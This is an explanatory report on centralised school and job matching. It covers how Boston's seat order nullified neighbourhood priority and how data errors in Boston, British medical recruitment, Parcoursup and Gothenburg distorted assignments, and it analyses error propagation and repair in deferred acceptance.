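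Removing neighbourhood priority would have changed the assignments of only 252 of the 8,333 applicants to K1, or 3 percent. Extending it to every seat would have changed 1,619, or 19 percent. Neighbourhood priority could therefore have mattered to many families, but the version Boston ran hardly affected them. The result did not depend on a particular lottery draw, since 500 redraws gave averages of 3 and 20 percent. In sixth grade, where more children already had a guaranteed place, the figures were 1 and 10 percent.

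| Rule | K1 applicants placed in a school near home |
|---|---|
| No neighbourhood priority | 46.2% |
| Priority at half the seats, priority seats first | 46.6% |
| Boston's actual system | 47.2% |
| Priority at half the seats, alternating with open seats | 49.0% |
| Priority at half the seats, open seats first | 54.8% |
| Priority at every seat | 57.4% |

Boston's actual system did slightly better than the pure version of its seat order because children from outside the walk zone who had a sibling at the school tried the open seats first. About a quarter of applicants got none of the schools they listed, which is partly why all the percentages look low.

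Reversing the order without changing the 50-50 split would have placed 691 more K1 applicants near home over the four years. That is almost three-quarters of the difference between no priority and priority at every seat.

The researchers also asked how small a priority would have produced the same results if the schools had filled open seats first. For K1, priority at 5 percent of seats would have placed 46.9 percent of applicants near home, and priority at 10 percent would have placed 47.6 percent. The actual figure was 47.2 percent, so the priority Boston advertised at half its seats was equivalent to priority at 5 to 10 percent.

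Tracking the share of families who got their first choice would not have revealed the problem. In K1, that share was 43 or 44 percent under every rule the researchers compared, because the seat order mostly changed which families got places at popular schools. The simplest way to find the problem was to rerun a past year's assignment with the priority switched off, which the city had the data to do from the start.

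### How the priority ended

In January 2012 Mayor Thomas Menino complained that children on the same street attended schools all over the city, and he promised a new system. More than 70 public meetings followed. Nearby children had priority for about half the seats at popular schools and should have won some of the open seats too, but they consistently held only about half the seats in total. A few supporters of neighbourhood schools were sure something was wrong but could not work out what.

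Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez, two of the economists who found the cause, had advised the school system since 2003. Sönmez writes that they had assumed schools' rules for choosing among applicants reflected the policies behind them. When they reran the assignments with no neighbourhood priority, they were surprised by how similar the results were to the real ones. In January 2013 they circulated *Priorities vs. Precedence*, a first version of the research, and they presented the findings to the mayor's advisory committee.

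School officials immediately proposed a compromise order: schools would fill half the priority seats, then all the open seats, then the remaining priority seats. It would have placed 50.7 percent of K1 applicants near home. But the committee was already moving towards a plan that gave each family a short list of schools based on the family's address. Supporters of wider choice thought this plan conceded enough to neighbourhood families. A regional planning council also warned that extra help for nearby children would hurt Black and Hispanic students, who relied more on schools outside their walk zones. In February the committee recommended the new plan with the old seat order, pending further study.

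Pathak and Sönmez then took their objection to the School Committee. In their slides, *Recommendation on Algorithm Processing* (2013), they said their aim was to ensure that officials implement policies transparently once they have chosen them. They argued that the city had so far misled the public by accident, but would be doing so deliberately if it carried on. Superintendent Carol Johnson agreed that the old order could not continue. She chose to drop the priority altogether because, she said, it did not "actually help students attend schools closer to home". On 13 March 2013 the School Committee approved the address-based plan without neighbourhood priority by six votes to one, the Jamaica Plain Gazette reported. The change covered elementary and middle schools, but high schools still had the 50-50 split and the old order when the economists published their working paper that April.

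### Implementation failure, specification failure or policy choice

Sönmez treats the episode as an implementation failure. The 1999 policy was a compromise meant to give nearby children a real advantage at half the seats, but the software gave them almost none. The 2018 article likewise calls the seat order an "oversight" and says Boston clearly did not intend it to undermine the priority. On this reading, the programmers failed to implement what the School Committee had decided.

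The programmers broke no written instruction. The policy set the number of priority seats, and the program provided that number, so a reviewer who compared the code with the policy line by line would have found no mismatch. In Boston's exam-school admissions, by contrast, wrong inputs caused errors.

The case for a specification failure starts from that gap. Both seat orders fit the words of the policy, and the sentence opening the remaining seats to students from outside the walk zone could suggest that those seats were mainly for them. The aim of a compromise does not settle the order either. The midpoint between the K1 results for no priority and full priority is 51.8 percent. Filling the open seats first gives a result three points above that midpoint, while the officials' compromise order gives one about a point below it. The city had to choose among several orders, whereas an ordinary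 coding error would have had one obvious correction.

Sönmez thinks officials might simply have corrected the order if they had learned of the problem before the address-based plan gained support. The 2013 debate may therefore show how much circumstances had changed since 1999, rather than that the original policy was unclear. But even if the policy's purpose ruled out an order with almost no effect, it did not determine which order should replace it.

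Boston's committee could have written a more precise policy if anyone had realised it was needed. India's Supreme Court, for example, ruled in 1992 that members of disadvantaged castes who win open positions on merit do not count against their group's quota. This amounts to filling the open positions first.

Most people probably would not have realised that the seat order mattered. Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2023), in *Reversing Reserves*, offered 1,013 Americans, all in the group with reserved seats, choices between pairs of admission systems and paid them to pick the one that gave them the better chance of a place. In the main estimates, 40 percent of choices fitted a rule of choosing the system with more reserved seats and ignoring the order, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *The Subtle Levers That Influence Affirmative Action*. People at a public meeting in 1999 would have been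 unlikely to notice the omission.

The remaining reading is that the seat order was an undisclosed policy choice. It decided which families got places at popular schools, which Boston had fought over for decades, and neither voters nor the School Committee had a say in it. Governments do use seat order to make policy. In 2019 the United States began filling the H-1B work visas reserved for people with advanced degrees after the general ones instead of before, which gave them a larger share of the visas. Earlier reversals of the visa order had bigger effects but attracted little public attention.

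However, there is no evidence that anyone in Boston chose the order for its effect before 2013. Specification failure best describes those years, because the committee never decided something it needed to decide. But when the advisory committee made its recommendation in February 2013, its members knew what the order did. Sönmez suspects that some of them liked a 50-50 split that looked like a concession to neighbourhood families but took almost nothing from the other side. If the School Committee had accepted the recommendation, the same software would have been carrying out a deliberate policy.

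## Wrong scores, rankings, capacities and distances

Boston's neighbourhood priority failed even though the program had accurate information about the children. At the city's exam schools, which select students on merit, officials used wrong information, ranking some applicants for two years by lower grades than they had earned. Authorities in Britain, France and Sweden have made similar mistakes with interview marks, numbers of seats and distances from home.

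Deferred acceptance guarantees stability only for the priorities on record, but the proof that it is strategy-proof works for any priorities, including wrong ones. If a clerk records a student's score incorrectly, the student still cannot gain by misreporting preferences, as long as the student's submitted preferences do not affect the recorded score.

When all schools rank applicants by the same score, deferred acceptance lets students choose in order of score. Suppose Ines, Jo and Kit score 92, 90 and 88. There are two schools with one seat each, and all three students prefer First School to Second School. Ines should get First, Jo Second and Kit nothing. If a clerk records Ines's score as 85, Jo gets First, Kit gets Second and Ines gets nothing. This assignment is stable for the recorded scores, but by the true scores Ines forms a blocking pair with each school. If the clerk records 89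 instead, Ines gets Second. In either case she could not have done better by submitting a different list, so the advice to be honest was sound, but it did not protect her from the clerk's error.

### Boston's exam-school grades

Boston's three exam schools take about 1,300 new students a year. CommonWealth Beacon reported that, at the time of the error, the schools admitted students on a combination of grade point average and a standardised test. Applicants also said which school they wanted most. This matches the example. If the schools fill their seats in order of the combined score, the process is strategy-proof and is stable with respect to the recorded scores.

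In December 2018 the district switched to a new student database. Two offices handled admissions information, and after the switch one of them did not have the latest version, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS*. Most of the students affected came from schools outside the district that grade from A to F. When staff converted those grades to the scale that most district schools use, the students received lower averages than they had earned.

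Over two admission rounds, the exam schools wrongly refused 62 students, 25 in the first round and 37 in the second. Of these, 56 came from schools outside the district. Another 90 students got into an exam school but missed the first choice that their real grades would have earned them. The schools also admitted 67 students who would not have got in with correct grades. In the example, Ines is like the students who were wrongly refused if the clerk records 85, and like those who missed their first choice if the clerk records 89. Kit is like the students who were wrongly admitted. The district's figures leave out students like Jo, who gets a better school because of someone else's bad luck.

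The mechanism remained strategy-proof, since no family could have avoided the error by ranking the schools differently. But the assignment was not stable for the true scores, because a refused student and a school that had admitted someone with a lower true score formed a blocking pair.

The district did not notice the error for two rounds, until a student's tutor called in the summer of 2020 to ask about a result. Officials investigated, found dozens of other cases, and recalculated admissions for everyone who had applied in either year. They offered places to the 62 students and transfers to the 90, who could move at once or wait a year. The 67 kept their places. The 25 students refused in the first round had by then spent a year at another school.

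Lawyers for Civil Rights, an advocacy group that opposed the admissions test, argued that the admissions process was arbitrary because the group saw no evidence that the students admitted by mistake in the first year had struggled. This is an objection to the purpose of the process, and the evidence for it is thin. Students admitted through a small error probably only just missed the cut-off, so even a very good test would predict that they would do about as well as those who only just passed it.

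The district made another mistake with grades in 2023. By then, students needed a B average to apply to an exam school, and each April the district told families whether their child qualified. That spring it wrongly told 26 sixth graders that they qualified and 41 that they did not, according to WBUR's *Boston Public Schools admits it sent incorrect exam school eligibility letters*. The district was already under state scrutiny for inaccurate data, and an external auditor was overseeing its records. In a letter to families, Boston Public Schools admitted that neither the auditor nor its own data office had caught the error before the notices went out.

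The district found this mistake before it sent invitations in May, so nobody lost a place. Checking the final assignment for blocking pairs would not have revealed it, because the district had told the 41 students they could not apply, so they would not have been in the data.

### Interview marks in British medical training

In 2018 the Royal College of Physicians ran the national recruitment round in which British doctors compete for posts in their third year of specialty training, known as ST3. Marks from several interview stations help decide each candidate's rank, and so which offers they get. Staff collected the marks in one spreadsheet and copied them into another with a different layout. According to National Health Executive, the copying mixed up marks from different stations and gave many candidates the wrong rank.

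The offers had gone out by 26 April, and some doctors had put down deposits on homes or arranged to move their families. Gabbatiss (2018) reported in *Hundreds of junior doctors have job offers revoked after computer error* that the College learned of the error on 3 May and decided to withdraw the offers, which covered 24 fields of medicine, and start again on 14 May. The Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh, a separate body that was supporting the trainees, said around 1,500 candidates were affected.

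The College's guarantee of a fair ranking by score was a promise to candidates, not a theorem. Its offers process could have given every candidate the best available post for their recorded rank and still treated hundreds of them unfairly.

The Royal College of Physicians told candidates in its *Apology for an error affecting ST3 medical specialty recruitment* (2018) that the cause was human error and not the IT systems. HCSA (2018), a hospital doctors' union, accepted that a person had made the mistake but said it had exposed serious weaknesses in the checks. The union was surprised that in 2018 the cause appeared to be copying and pasting between Excel spreadsheets. The union has the stronger argument. People who copy large tables by hand will sometimes get a column wrong, so the process needs a check that catches such errors before any offers go out.

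The union said the simplest remedy would have been to honour the original offers where possible, and it feared that a rerun would cause more chaos. The College replied that it could be fair to all candidates only by using their real scores. Boston avoided this choice by giving places to the students it had wrongly refused and letting the others keep theirs. A hospital cannot so easily add a training post for each doctor wrongly denied one, because every post needs a salary and supervision. Without extra posts, honouring the original offers would have left some candidates with higher true scores worse off than candidates with lower ones.

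The College's statements say when it learned of the error but not who spotted it. Medibuddy's *ST3 job offers* (2018), a blog post by an exam-preparation company, credits a few candidates, who noticed that the marks on their individual mark sheets did not match their scores on Oriel, the online recruitment system. The company is not an ideal source, but its account is plausible because candidates were the people most likely to compare the two. In its *ST3 offers update*, the Royal College of Physicians said that it was about to make what it expected to be the final offers and promised a thorough internal review. An external review on behalf of the four UK health departments was to follow.

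A similar problem arose in anaesthetics in autumn 2021, when recruiters wrongly told candidates for ST3 posts that they were "unappointable". IT World Canada reported that seven recruitment regions had each kept interview scores in a separate spreadsheet, with no common template or naming convention. Staff amended the scores by hand and then entered them all in a master spreadsheet. Here too, a candidate alerted the recruitment office to a possible error, in an email appended to Health Education England's *HEE Anaesthetics Recruitment Significant Incident Final Report* (2021).

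The most recent British case involves an exam that physicians must pass before moving into fields such as cardiology. In 2025 the Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians told 222 doctors that they had failed a written exam which, in 2023, it had told them they had passed. Another 61 doctors, originally told they had failed, had passed. AusDoc's *Medical college reveals the blunder* quotes the Federation as saying that the error occurred when it uploaded answers from the digital exam provider and aligned them with its own answer key. The exam does not allocate posts, but a doctor who wrongly fails it cannot compete for the posts that require it. As in the 2018 case, the original data could have been entirely correct, and the error came from combining them. This error took about 18 months to come to light.

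### Offers beyond capacity in France

Parcoursup is the French government's platform for admission to higher education. In 2019 it handled 6.9 million applications from 898,054 candidates to more than 14,500 programmes. Each programme ranks its applicants, and the platform makes offers in that order. When a candidate refuses an offer, the place becomes available to someone lower in the ranking.

Parcoursup's process resembles deferred acceptance with the schools making the offers, except that candidates make each decision themselves over several weeks. Gale and Shapley's theorem would guarantee a stable result if every candidate always held on to their best offer and the process continued until no programme had another offer to make. But Parcoursup sets response deadlines, and in 2019 its admission phase was due to end on 19 July, so its result is not guaranteed to be exactly stable, though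 it may be close to stable.

When the admission phase opened on the evening of 15 May 2019, a fault caused just under 400 programmes to make far more offers than they had places for. Candidates accepted places that did not exist, and some turned down real offers from other programmes.

The opposition deputy Maxime Minot asked the government about the episode that month. In *Parcoursup*, he gives the explanation then in circulation, that schools had confused the list of candidates to call with the waiting list. A programme that does this makes immediate offers to people who should have waited for a place to become free. Minot also blamed the platform, which had had problems the year before and which he thought was still not well designed or well explained to students and institutions. In its written answer, the ministry described abnormally high rates of offers at certain programmes but did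 not say who had made the mistake.

Schools may have entered the wrong information, and the platform may also have been at fault. One programme might confuse two lists through carelessness, but if nearly 400 did so in the same year, the form or the instructions were probably confusing. The platform could also have caught the error, whoever made it. The ministry's staff found the problem on 16 May by comparing offers with capacity during routine daily checks. Running the same comparison the day before would have stopped the offers from going out.

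By the morning of 17 May the ministry had corrected the error by resetting the files of the candidates concerned and sending new offers that matched the programmes' real capacities. Other candidates went back to the waiting list in the order the programme had ranked them. The ministry restored any offers that they had turned down elsewhere and gave everyone an extra day to answer offers received on 15 and 16 May.

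In a letter to schools, published by the teachers' union SNES, two ministers' offices said that these steps had ensured that applications were treated without any distortion. This is a reasonable description of the rankings, because the ministry acted before the false offers had shaped many later rounds, but it leaves out the experience of students who had an offer on Wednesday and were on a waiting list by Friday. The ministry also pointed out that candidates received an average of 4.2 offers that year, up from 3.6 in 2018, and that the average wait fell from 8 days to 4.5. These averages cover all candidates in the main phase, so they don't show how those who lost an offer fared.

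For 2020 the ministry added a period of checks before admissions opened, and it reported no difficulties that year.

### Straight lines across a river in Gothenburg

In spring 2020, Gothenburg, Sweden, began using an algorithm to place children in schools, which administrators had previously done by hand with spreadsheets. Swedish law says that children should get the school their parents choose unless that would keep another child from getting a place near home. A city that uses distance to decide between children must measure the walking or cycling route, but Gothenburg's system measured the straight-line distance.

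A large river divides the city, so a school on the far bank may be one kilometre away in a straight line but many kilometres away by the nearest crossing. The system treated such schools as close. It sent about a hundred children from Majorna, a central district, across the river to Lindholmen, a journey by tram, bus and boat. Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who now studies digital technology, describes these results in a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule* (Foundation for European Progressive Studies, 2025). Her son was one of the children placed. Four of his classmates who lived on the same block were sent to four different schools.

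The city's own rules, set out in Göteborgs Stad's *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020), used the correct measure, which was distance by walking or cycling route. They promised a school within about two kilometres for the youngest children, four for the middle years and eight for the oldest. About 12,000 children were due to start at a new school. The share who got their first choice fell from 88 percent in 2019 to 78 percent in 2020, and the share who got none of their choices rose from 4 to 13 percent. The city warned against comparing the two years, because families could list five schools in 2020 but only three in 2019. However, a longer list should make it easier to get at least one listed school, so the change cannot explain why more children got none.

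No proven guarantee covered these families. Kronblad writes in an article published by FEPS (2025) that the city programmed the system to consider only distance, not parents' choices. Such a system would be strategy-proof, but this would be useless to parents, since no list could change the result. The city's auditors said more mildly that the system had not taken enough account of parents' preferences. The figures fit either version, because many families' first choice is the nearest school anyway. The city failed to meet a legal requirement, partly because of false inputs (the wrong distances and some incorrect school addresses) and partly because the procedure gave too little weight to parents' choices.

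Gothenburg also had warnings. According to the auditors' report, which Kronblad summarises, the school authority ignored headteachers and the software's developers when they pointed out that the software was using straight-line distances. It then issued the placements after only a few spot checks. The official formally responsible for the decisions had not seen them. The authority avoided a full review partly because it feared administrators would be tempted to change individual placements.

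That fear had some basis. An outside review commissioned by the authority found that parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on the staff who handled placements, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020). The reviewers found no child in the sample they checked who had wrongly got a place as a result. They also found that the authority had no proper system for tracking cases, which created a risk that staff had changed decisions without good reason. But the authority could have checked every child's distance without letting anyone alter individual placements.

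#### How many children were affected

Published counts range from about 450 to more than 1,400, mainly because they measure different things. According to Kronblad's chapter, the city offered another school to 450 children whom it had placed beyond its distance limit. The city's own figure, in *Grundskoleförvaltningen är klar med ansökningar om skolbyten* (Göteborgs Stad, 2020), is about 500 new decisions, some for children entitled to a new place for other reasons.

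The figure of about 700, from Kronblad's article, is the number of children who had to spend all of lower secondary school at the wrong school. The two groups hardly overlap, since the first was offered new places and the second never got a correction. Together they include between 1,100 and 1,200 children. This fits Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech seminar* (2022), which reports that over 1,000 children would have gone to a different school if the code had followed school law.

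The highest specific figure is in *En rättssäker digital offentlighet* (Ådahl, 2025), a motion in the Swedish parliament that refers to more than 1,400 wrong placements without explaining how they were counted. The city's percentages imply that roughly 1,400 children got none of the schools they had listed. If the figure comes from there, it overstates the number of errors, because some of those children would have missed all their choices under any system.

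An exact count of wrong placements may not be possible, because it requires correct placements to compare against, and Kronblad notes that a great many different combinations would have been lawful. A child sent to the local school under one lawful system might have gone elsewhere under another. The clearest cases are the children placed beyond the distance limit, because those placements broke the city's own numerical rule. Many others were affected only indirectly. When a child from Majorna took a seat in Lindholmen, a child living nearby could lose it and need a place elsewhere, which starts what economists call a rejection chain.

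#### Corrections and the court case

The city let families choose between the new place and the old one and promised that no child would lose a place they wanted to keep, so seats given out by mistake stayed occupied. Families could separately ask to change schools. In July the city refused about 1,600 of some 2,100 such requests, largely because the schools they wanted were full.

Kronblad had sued the city in May 2020. She asked the court to declare the whole process unlawful, so that the city would have to redo every placement. She did not ask for a different school for her son. She argued that the software had broken the law on distance and parents' choices, and that it had made the decisions by itself, which Swedish law did not yet allow in municipalities. The city replied that the software had only supported human decisions, but offered no evidence. The court did not require any, and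 ruled that Kronblad had to prove her claims. She had asked for the code in about 20 emails and never received it, so she tried to work out how it operated from the placements, but the court found this insufficient.

In March 2021, while Kronblad's last appeal was pending, the city's auditors published their findings and gave the school board the more serious of their two grades of formal criticism, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021). The auditors independently confirmed Kronblad's main points about distance and parents' choices, which matters because she was a party to the dispute and is also its main chronicler. She sent their report to the Supreme Administrative Court, which declined to hear the case and gave no reasons. No court ever examined the algorithm. Ådahl's motion proposes requiring public bodies to prove that their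 automated decisions are correct, and requiring the authority to look for others affected by the same fault when one person wins a case.

The city had already given children in the upper years a right to a school within six kilometres instead of eight, starting in January 2021 (Göteborgs Stad, *Nya regler för skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola*, 2020). It had also stopped giving places at popular schools to the children who lived closest, and instead gave priority to the child who would have the longest journey to another school. Suppose one child lives 500 metres from a school and 700 metres from the next one, while another lives one kilometre from the first school and five from the next. The new rule favours the second child, whereas the old one favoured the first. The new rule is arguably fairer, but it depends on the distances to at least two schools for each child, so an error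 in measuring routes can affect the result in more ways.

### Shared faults and different remedies

Most of these faults arose when information passed between two systems or organisations. Boston's staff converted grades from other schools, British recruiters copied marks between spreadsheets, and French programmes sent their settings to a national platform. Gothenburg is the exception, because its authority chose the wrong measure of distance and kept it after people who understood the consequences had objected.

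In each case, the authority could have compared its data with a more reliable record before announcing results. Boston had access to applicants' original grades, the Royal College had the interviewers' marks, Parcoursup had figures for the number of places in each programme, and Gothenburg had maps.

Boston and Gothenburg let people who had gained from the errors keep their places, while the Royal College and the French ministry withdrew offers. Timing explains part of the difference. The French offers were less than two days old, whereas some of Boston's wrongly admitted students had already finished a year at their new school. The cost of extra places also mattered.

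The cases also differ in whether anyone could work out the correct result. Boston and the Royal College could rerun the same process with the true scores and see who should have had each place. Gothenburg could correct its distances, but it would also have had to decide how much weight to give parents' choices before it could tell which children were in the wrong school.

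## How one wrong input changes other people's assignments

A centralised match assigns all places together, so a mistake about one applicant can move people who have no connection with that applicant. This can happen in the three-student market used to explain deferred acceptance. Schools a and b have one seat each. Students 1 and 2 prefer a to b, and student 3 wants only b. School a ranks 1 above 2, and school b ranks 2 first, then 3, then 1. With correct information, student 1 goes to a, student 2 goes to b, and student 3 is unmatched.

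Now suppose student 2 falsely claims to have a sibling at school a, and the claim puts student 2 at the top of the school's ranking.

1. Students 1 and 2 apply to a, and student 3 applies to b. School a holds 2 and rejects 1. School b holds 3.
2. Student 1 applies to b, which ranks 3 above 1 and rejects 1.
3. Student 1 has no other school to try, so the held places become final.

Student 2 now gets a, student 3 keeps b, and student 1 is unmatched. School b's seat went to a different student even though b had perfect information. *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice* (Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) uses this market to show that an error at one school can change rejections at another.

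As with the wrong grades in Boston, the mechanism is still strategy-proof, but the assignment is stable only for the recorded priorities. Under the true priorities, student 1 and school a are a blocking pair. *Playing the system* (Bjerre-Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) calls a mechanism "deception-proof" if nobody can gain by faking the facts behind their priority, and proves that deferred acceptance is not deception-proof.

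### Direct harm, indirect harm and justified envy

*Post-Match Error Mitigation for Deferred Acceptance* (Gale, Marian and Pennock, 2024) counts the people affected by an error by comparing each student's place with the one they would have had in an error-free match. (This is Abraham Gale, not the Gale of Gale and Shapley.) A student left with a worse place is directly harmed if the error concerned that student, and indirectly harmed if it concerned someone else. Direct and indirect help are defined the same way for students left with a better place. A student has justified envy if they form a blocking pair with some school under the true priorities.

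In the example, the error concerned student 2, so student 1 counts as only indirectly harmed, despite losing a seat directly because of the false claim. Student 3 is indirectly helped, because the wrongly admitted student leaves a seat free somewhere else. Under Gale and colleagues' own definitions, this is a counterexample to their claim that errors of this type help nobody indirectly.

More students can have justified envy than lose a seat, and the difference depends on the type of error. Suppose a popular school with C seats loses each application with probability p. On average, C × p students lose a seat they should have had, and C × p/(1 − p) have justified envy. If the school has 100 seats and loses a fifth of its applications, it fills those seats from about the top 125 applicants, with about 25 of their applications missing. About twenty of the 25 students should have been admitted,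 and the other five have justified envy only because they rank above someone who was admitted.

Wrongly promoting students causes far more envy. Suppose a school has C seats and A applicants, and it moves N randomly chosen students whom it should have rejected to the top of its list. The N students they push out all have justified envy, and so does every other rejected student who ranks above the lowest promoted student in the correct ranking. The promoted students divide the other rejected applicants in that ranking into N + 1 groups that are equal in size on average, and only the bottom group has no justified envy. The expected number of students with justified envy is therefore N + (A − C − N) × N/(N + 1). With 320 applicants, 100 seats and ten promoted students, the total is about 200, although only ten students lost a seat at that school.

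### How far a rejection chain runs

A student who wrongly loses a seat applies to the next school on their list and may displace someone there, who then applies elsewhere. This rejection chain ends when a displaced student reaches a school with a free seat or runs out of schools. The free seat may be the one the wrongly admitted student would otherwise have taken.

If preferences are random, the length of a chain depends mainly on the share of schools with free seats. In the model in *Signal to noise in matching markets* (2016), each new application has the same chance of reaching such a school, so the expected number of steps is one divided by that share. If a tenth of schools have free seats, a chain takes ten steps on average.

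*Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets* (Kojima and Pathak, 2009) studies rejection chains that schools could start deliberately. A school can sometimes gain by rejecting a student it wants, if the resulting chain leads a student it prefers to apply. The paper proves that the share of schools able to gain this way falls towards zero as a market grows, provided that applicants' lists stay short. Many schools in a large market with short lists have vacancies, and a displaced student is much more likely to apply to one of them than to the school where the chain began. Short lists are a realistic assumption for the residency match, where applicants listed about 15 of more than 3,000 programmes, and for New York, which then limited lists to twelve choices.

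However, the result does not cover every school, since chains can still return to a few extremely popular ones. It also concerns only whether a chain returns to its starting point, and a chain can harm many people without returning.

Chains are longest when all the students rank the schools in the same order and all the schools rank the students in the same order. If there are ten students and ten schools with one seat each, the best student should then get the best school, the second-best student the second-best school, and so on. If the best school admits the tenth student by mistake, the best student takes the second school, the second student takes the third, and the chain continues until the ninth student takes the tenth school. One error has moved nine other students down a place. Real families agree much less than this, but many of them want the same few schools.

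Gale and colleagues simulated a market between these extremes, with 900 students and ten schools of 100 seats each. Each ranking gave equal weight to a shared popularity score and individual taste. They ran each simulation 100 times. When the most popular school wrongly promoted ten students, it displaced ten others directly, and about five more lost out further along the chains. The number of students harmed along the chains grew roughly in proportion to the number wrongly promoted.

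These chains are short, but the simulated market had 100 more seats than students, and a chain can end when a displaced student takes an empty seat. In a city where the acceptable schools are all full, the same error would probably affect more students.

### The Lab School's late offers

In April 2019 New York's education department told 144 students they had a place at the Lab School for Collaborative Studies, a selective public high school that had rejected them. A department official blamed an error in how the school had ranked its applicants, according to Chalkbeat's *Initially rejected, 144 students learn they were accepted*. Many of the students had already accepted places elsewhere. The students originally admitted kept their offers.

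The previous year, more than 3,300 students had applied for Lab's 103 ninth-grade seats. With the late offers, officials expected 185 new students instead of the usual 120, according to Chalkbeat's *After Lab School admissions error, NYC officials remove deadline to accept offers* (2019). They based this on past years, when 56 percent of general education students and 63 percent of students with disabilities accepted their offers. At those rates, 80 to 91 of the 144 students would accept. The department gave families until the end of the week to decide, but dropped the deadline after a parent council objected.

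Eric Goldberg, a member of that council whose daughter was one of the 144, asked what had happened at the other schools. If a student who should have been placed at Lab had taken a seat elsewhere, that seat might have belonged to another child. He argued that the city could not make a "surgical correction" at one school, because each placement in the match depended on the others. The department replied that only a small number of the 144 came from any one school and that its first-round offers already allowed for some students leaving.

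The department's reply is about empty seats, but Goldberg was asking who should have had those seats originally. If one of the 144 took the last seat at another school, another student went to a school lower on their list, even if the first school coped well when the student who took the seat later left. So Goldberg was right about how the match works. But the students Lab admitted by mistake also left seats free elsewhere, so some other students will have gained. Only a rerun of the match could show how many students gained or lost.

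Alvin Roth, who helped design the city's match but had not followed its operations for at least a decade, wrote that he might have recommended rerunning the algorithm with the correct inputs, identifying the students the error had harmed, and offering them the places they should have had. He thought the number of harmed students might be manageable, because chains of changed assignments tend to be short when there are hundreds of programmes and each student lists at most a dozen. He also hoped the city would in future check the inputs before announcing the results.

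Roth's proposal goes further than correcting assignments at Lab alone, because it would also find students who lost places at other schools. He expects the chains of displacement to be short, which is reasonable for the city as a whole but less certain for this error. A school as popular as Lab attracts strong applicants, who can displace others at the next popular school on their lists.

#### Who could have noticed

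Parents discovered the error by asking why Lab had turned down their children and admitted classmates with weaker records. Two weeks later the department announced that a separate ranking error had caused Lab Middle School, in the same building, to wrongly reject 51 students. The middle school had previewed its offers without noticing a problem, and the error was discovered only when a parent asked for their child's ranking, according to Chalkbeat's *Lab Middle School experiences admissions snafu, weeks after high school problems*.

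Six years earlier, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Education's High School* (2013) had found that no unit in the department monitored how selective high schools ranked applicants. The auditors examined five programmes, which had ranked 4,075 students. Of these, 319 did not appear to meet the programme's own criteria, and 92 of the 319 had won places there. The programmes had also left 1,946 apparently qualified students unranked. The rules allowed this, but many of the unranked students had higher scores than some whom the same programme ranked. The auditors recommended that the department periodically review a sample of rankings, and it generally agreed with their recommendations.

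### What a repair can restore

Before the offers go out, the organisers can fix an error by correcting the input and running the match again. Afterwards, they usually have to withdraw an offer, violate a true priority or add a seat. In the example market, suppose school a discovers the false claim once student 2 has an offer from a and student 3 has one from b. The only stable assignment with one seat at each school sends 1 to a and 2 to b, so restoring it means taking the seat at b from student 3, who did nothing wrong. If nobody is to lose an offer, school a must either leave student 1 with nothing, which violates the true priorities, or find a second seat.

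Gale and colleagues compare three repairs that keep every offer and add seats instead.

| Repair | Who gets a new offer | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | Students whom the error itself kept out of the school | Losses along the chains, and some justified envy |
| Stability restoration | Every applicant who ranks above the weakest student the school admitted | Losses along the chains |
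| Best of both | Every student who did worse than in an error-free match | Some justified envy |

New York's response was reportedly direct only. If a school has lost a fifth of its applications, this repair raises its intake to 1.2 times the planned size, while stability restoration raises it to 1.25 times. The small additional increase is probably worth accepting to remove the envy. But stability restoration becomes impractical when a school has wrongly promoted students. With four of them, the school would have to admit about 80 percent of the applicants it had otherwise rejected.

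"Best of both" is essentially Roth's proposal. In the simulation with ten wrongly promoted students, it needs about 15 extra seats, some of which may be at schools that made no mistake. If the chains are long, it needs many more seats, because it has to compensate everyone along them.

Even adding seats to correct an error may come too late, because students' preferences change once they have made plans. Gale and colleagues describe a top school that opened new seats after an error, but many students refused them because the school would now have fewer resources per student. Those students stayed where the error had put them and kept seats that other children should have had. Students who accept new seats leave old ones that others may want, and filling those would take another round of offers.

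Letting students keep every offer also rewards anyone who caused the error deliberately. Boston let wrongly admitted exam-school students stay, which its superintendent called a "no-harm stance" in CommonWealth Beacon, but the district had made that mistake itself. In the example market, the same policy would let student 2 benefit from a lie. English authorities have withdrawn offers after finding false addresses. This removes the reward but can leave empty a place that another student should have had from the start.

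One way to limit disruption is to find the new stable assignment that moves the fewest people, the problem studied in *Deepening the (Parameterized) Complexity Analysis of Incremental Stable Matching Problems* (2022). Experiments in *Theory of and Experiments on Minimally Invasive Stability Preservation* (2021) found that tolerating a few blocking pairs preserves much more of the original match. Another approach is to choose, before any error occurs, a stable assignment that is likely to remain stable if some rankings change. *Robust Stable Matchings* (2026) analyses which assignments do. That approach can help only when a market has several stable assignments, and the example market has just one.

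### Which claims to check before the match

After a Danish reform gave more weight to home address in high-school admissions, address changes before the application deadline more than doubled in the areas where moving could help. When Copenhagen began to require further proof of residence from minors, the increase almost disappeared, which suggests that most of the extra moves had existed only on paper. Applicants from richer households accounted for most of these moves.

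Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues simulated the assignment without false moves and estimate that the manipulation affected about 26 percent of applicants who did not enrol at their first choice. They describe the affected applicants in one place as students who would otherwise have had an offer and in another as students with justified envy. These two groups can differ greatly in size when some applicants receive undeserved priority, so the share who lost a seat may be below 26 percent.

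An authority could verify every claim before the match, but many claims don't affect who gets a seat. Suppose a school has two seats and would normally rank Amir first, Beth second and Cleo third. Amir claims some extra priority and Cleo claims even more. Amir will get a seat whether or not his claim is true, because only Cleo could overtake him. Cleo will get the other seat if her claim is true, and Beth will get it if not, so the school needs to check only Cleo's claim.

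Bansal and colleagues call a claim pivotal if its truth changes whom the school chooses under at least one possible outcome of the other unchecked claims. For a school with q seats, let L be the number of applicants already certain to rank above the claimant even if the claim is true, and let M be the largest number who could rank above the claimant if it is false. They prove that the claim is pivotal if and only if L < q ≤ M and at least one applicant could rank above the claimant only if the claim is false. Amir's claim is not pivotal, because M is 1 and q is 2. Cleo's is pivotal, because L is 0 and M is 2.

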